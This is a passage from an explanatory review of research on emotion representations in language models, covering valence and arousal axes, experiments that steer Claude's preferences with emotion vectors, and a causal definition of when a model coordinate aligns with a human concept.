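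Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner use people's reports of their feelings to argue that there are 27 kinds of emotion, connected by gradients, which would make two axes far too few. The first two components of Claude's emotion vectors leave 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the rest could reflect finer human distinctions or quirks of the stories. Hollowell's clusters of emotions look more like gradients than sharp categories, since about a third of the assignments changed when the clustering algorithm had a different random starting point.

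Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that people construct emotions using concepts they learn from their culture. If so, no single set of ratings is the right reference for everyone. Russell and Mehrabian's ratings came from 300 people half a century ago. When Hollowell used two newer sets of ratings, the correlation with arousal was 0.50 for one and 0.64 for the other.

Psychologists also disagree about how emotions are arranged on the two scales. Russell's early work placed them in a circle. According to Choi and Weber, many researchers now prefer a V shape, with neutral states at the bottom, because very pleasant and very unpleasant states both tend to be arousing. Choi and Weber and Sun and colleagues used the same collection of Reddit comments, but the first group reports a V in its models and the second reports a circle.

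Sun and colleagues measured circularity by dividing the emotions' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. The best layer in each model scored 4.1 for Llama and 3.1 and 2.8 for the Qwen models. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so only Llama's emotions clearly form a ring.

### Steering a model's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the emotion vectors affect what Claude prefers. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Claude chose between the activities in every pair, presented in both orders, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. They also asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation along each emotion vector on the words describing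 the activity. Activation along the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74.

The steering test added each of 35 emotion vectors, one at a time, to Claude's activations on the words for half of the activities, and left the other half unsteered. Each vector was scaled to half the length of an average activation. "Blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well activation along the vector had predicted preferences before steering.

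This supports the use claim, because the vectors that predicted preferences also changed them in the expected direction. But a single valence direction could produce the whole result. Suppose each emotion vector is

*v*ₑ = *a*ₑ*u* + *r*ₑ

where *u* is the valence direction, *a*ₑ is how pleasant the emotion is, and *r*ₑ is everything else about it. If only *u* affects preferences, a vector with a higher *a*ₑ will both predict preferences more positively and raise them more when added. The correlation across vectors could then be high even if nothing specific to hostility or bliss had any effect. Researchers could test this by removing *u* from every vector and repeating the experiment.

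Sun and colleagues steered valence and arousal separately while models answered neutral prompts. An automatic scorer rated the answers from 1 to 5 on each scale. Steering towards pleasant raised valence by 0.75, and steering the other way lowered it by 0.73. Steering arousal up raised it by 0.50, and steering it down lowered it by 0.16, with almost no effect on valence in either case.

Steering valence also raised arousal, by 0.49 when steering towards pleasant and by 0.22 when steering towards unpleasant. This matches human ratings, since people tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones. However, almost any method of making a model write very pleasant or unpleasant text might have the same effect.

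### What steering leaves open

If adding a vector makes text more fearful, that doesn't show that the model has a single fear direction, because other directions may do the same. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, text-based and image-based vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, but they had similar effects when added while a model processed images of faces. In one model, the image-based vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96, making it about 140 times more probable. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its length.

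As with refusal, steering doesn't show that a model normally relies on a direction, since the added vector can be much larger than anything that occurs naturally. Removing the direction is a better test. Xing and colleagues found that removing the space spanned by their six vectors made the models much worse at recognising emotions than removing a random space with the same number of dimensions did.

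Successful steering is even weaker evidence that a model's emotion concepts are structured like people's. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), an external classifier detected the intended emotion in steered text in 37 of 40 scenarios. This shows that the labels broadly describe the effects of steering, but a "fear" vector could pass this test even if the model relates fear to anger and surprise quite differently from the way people do.

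The preference experiment needs a human counterpart. Researchers could tell people that an activity would make them feel blissful, hostile or one of the other 33 emotions, then ask whether they would choose it. If the emotions that changed people's choices most also changed Claude's most, even among the unpleasant emotions, this would be evidence that Claude uses these concepts as people do. If the results matched only in that bliss made activities more appealing and hostility made them less so, they would show just that people and Claude both distinguish pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

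### A stricter, causal definition of alignment

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define alignment in a way that reverses the steering test. The researcher changes the concept in the world or the input, rather than an activation, and watches how the model's coordinate responds. In their example, a person has a knob for each concept and a display of the model's coordinates. If turning the "colour" knob moves one coordinate in a simple way, the person can name that coordinate "colour".

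Formally, each coordinate *M*ⱼ that is to receive a name must have the form

*M*ⱼ = μⱼ(*G*_π(*j*), *N*ⱼ)

Here π(*j*) picks out the one human concept that belongs to coordinate *j*, *G*_π(*j*) is that concept's value, and *N*ⱼ is random noise. Every concept in question needs at least one coordinate, and two conditions must hold:

- As long as the concept stays fixed, the coordinate doesn't change, even if someone forcibly changes the other concepts.
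- As the concept increases, the coordinate's average value always rises or always falls.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which means no coordinate mixes several concepts. The second condition makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. For example, a coordinate that depends only on temperature and is highest for lukewarm water is disentangled. However, it isn't aligned with temperature, because it rises and then falls as the water gets warmer.

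A coordinate can correlate highly with valence and still fail the first condition. Suppose valence and arousal are independent and vary equally, and a model's coordinate equals valence + 0.3 × arousal. Its correlation with valence is 0.96, higher than Claude's 0.81. But the coordinate also rises when an event becomes more exciting without becoming more pleasant, so someone who had named it "valence" would wrongly conclude that the event had become more pleasant.

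Some of Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments change little in the prompt except one quantity. In one, they varied the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user reports having taken, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000. Activation along the "terrified" vector rose with the dose in later layers, as expected from its label. But a larger dose makes the situation both more unpleasant and more arousing, so the test can't show whether the vector responds to fear in particular.

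To test a valence axis properly, researchers would need pairs of texts that differ in arousal but not in valence. For example, a student might celebrate passing an exam by dancing with friends in one version and lying quietly in the sun in the other. If people rate both versions as equally pleasant, the model's valence score should be the same for both, and its arousal score should be higher for the dancing. In Hollowell's data, the valence component had a correlation of only −0.13 with human arousal ratings, and the arousal component had a correlation of −0.02 with valence ratings. These low correlations are encouraging, but they come from comparing different words rather than changing one property at a time.

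The simplest version of the definition assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others. The 171 emotions can't all meet it, because someone who becomes terrified also becomes less calm. Marconato and colleagues also cover concepts that are independent only in groups and concepts that influence each other. These cases fit emotions better.

Steering would still be necessary after a direction passed this test, since a coordinate could follow a concept perfectly without affecting the model's output. The definition is also relative to a particular person's concepts, because Marconato and colleagues regard interpretability as subjective. A doctor and a patient may need different concepts to understand the same prediction. If two people differ on whether "anxious" includes eager anticipation, a direction could meet both conditions for one of them and fail for the other.
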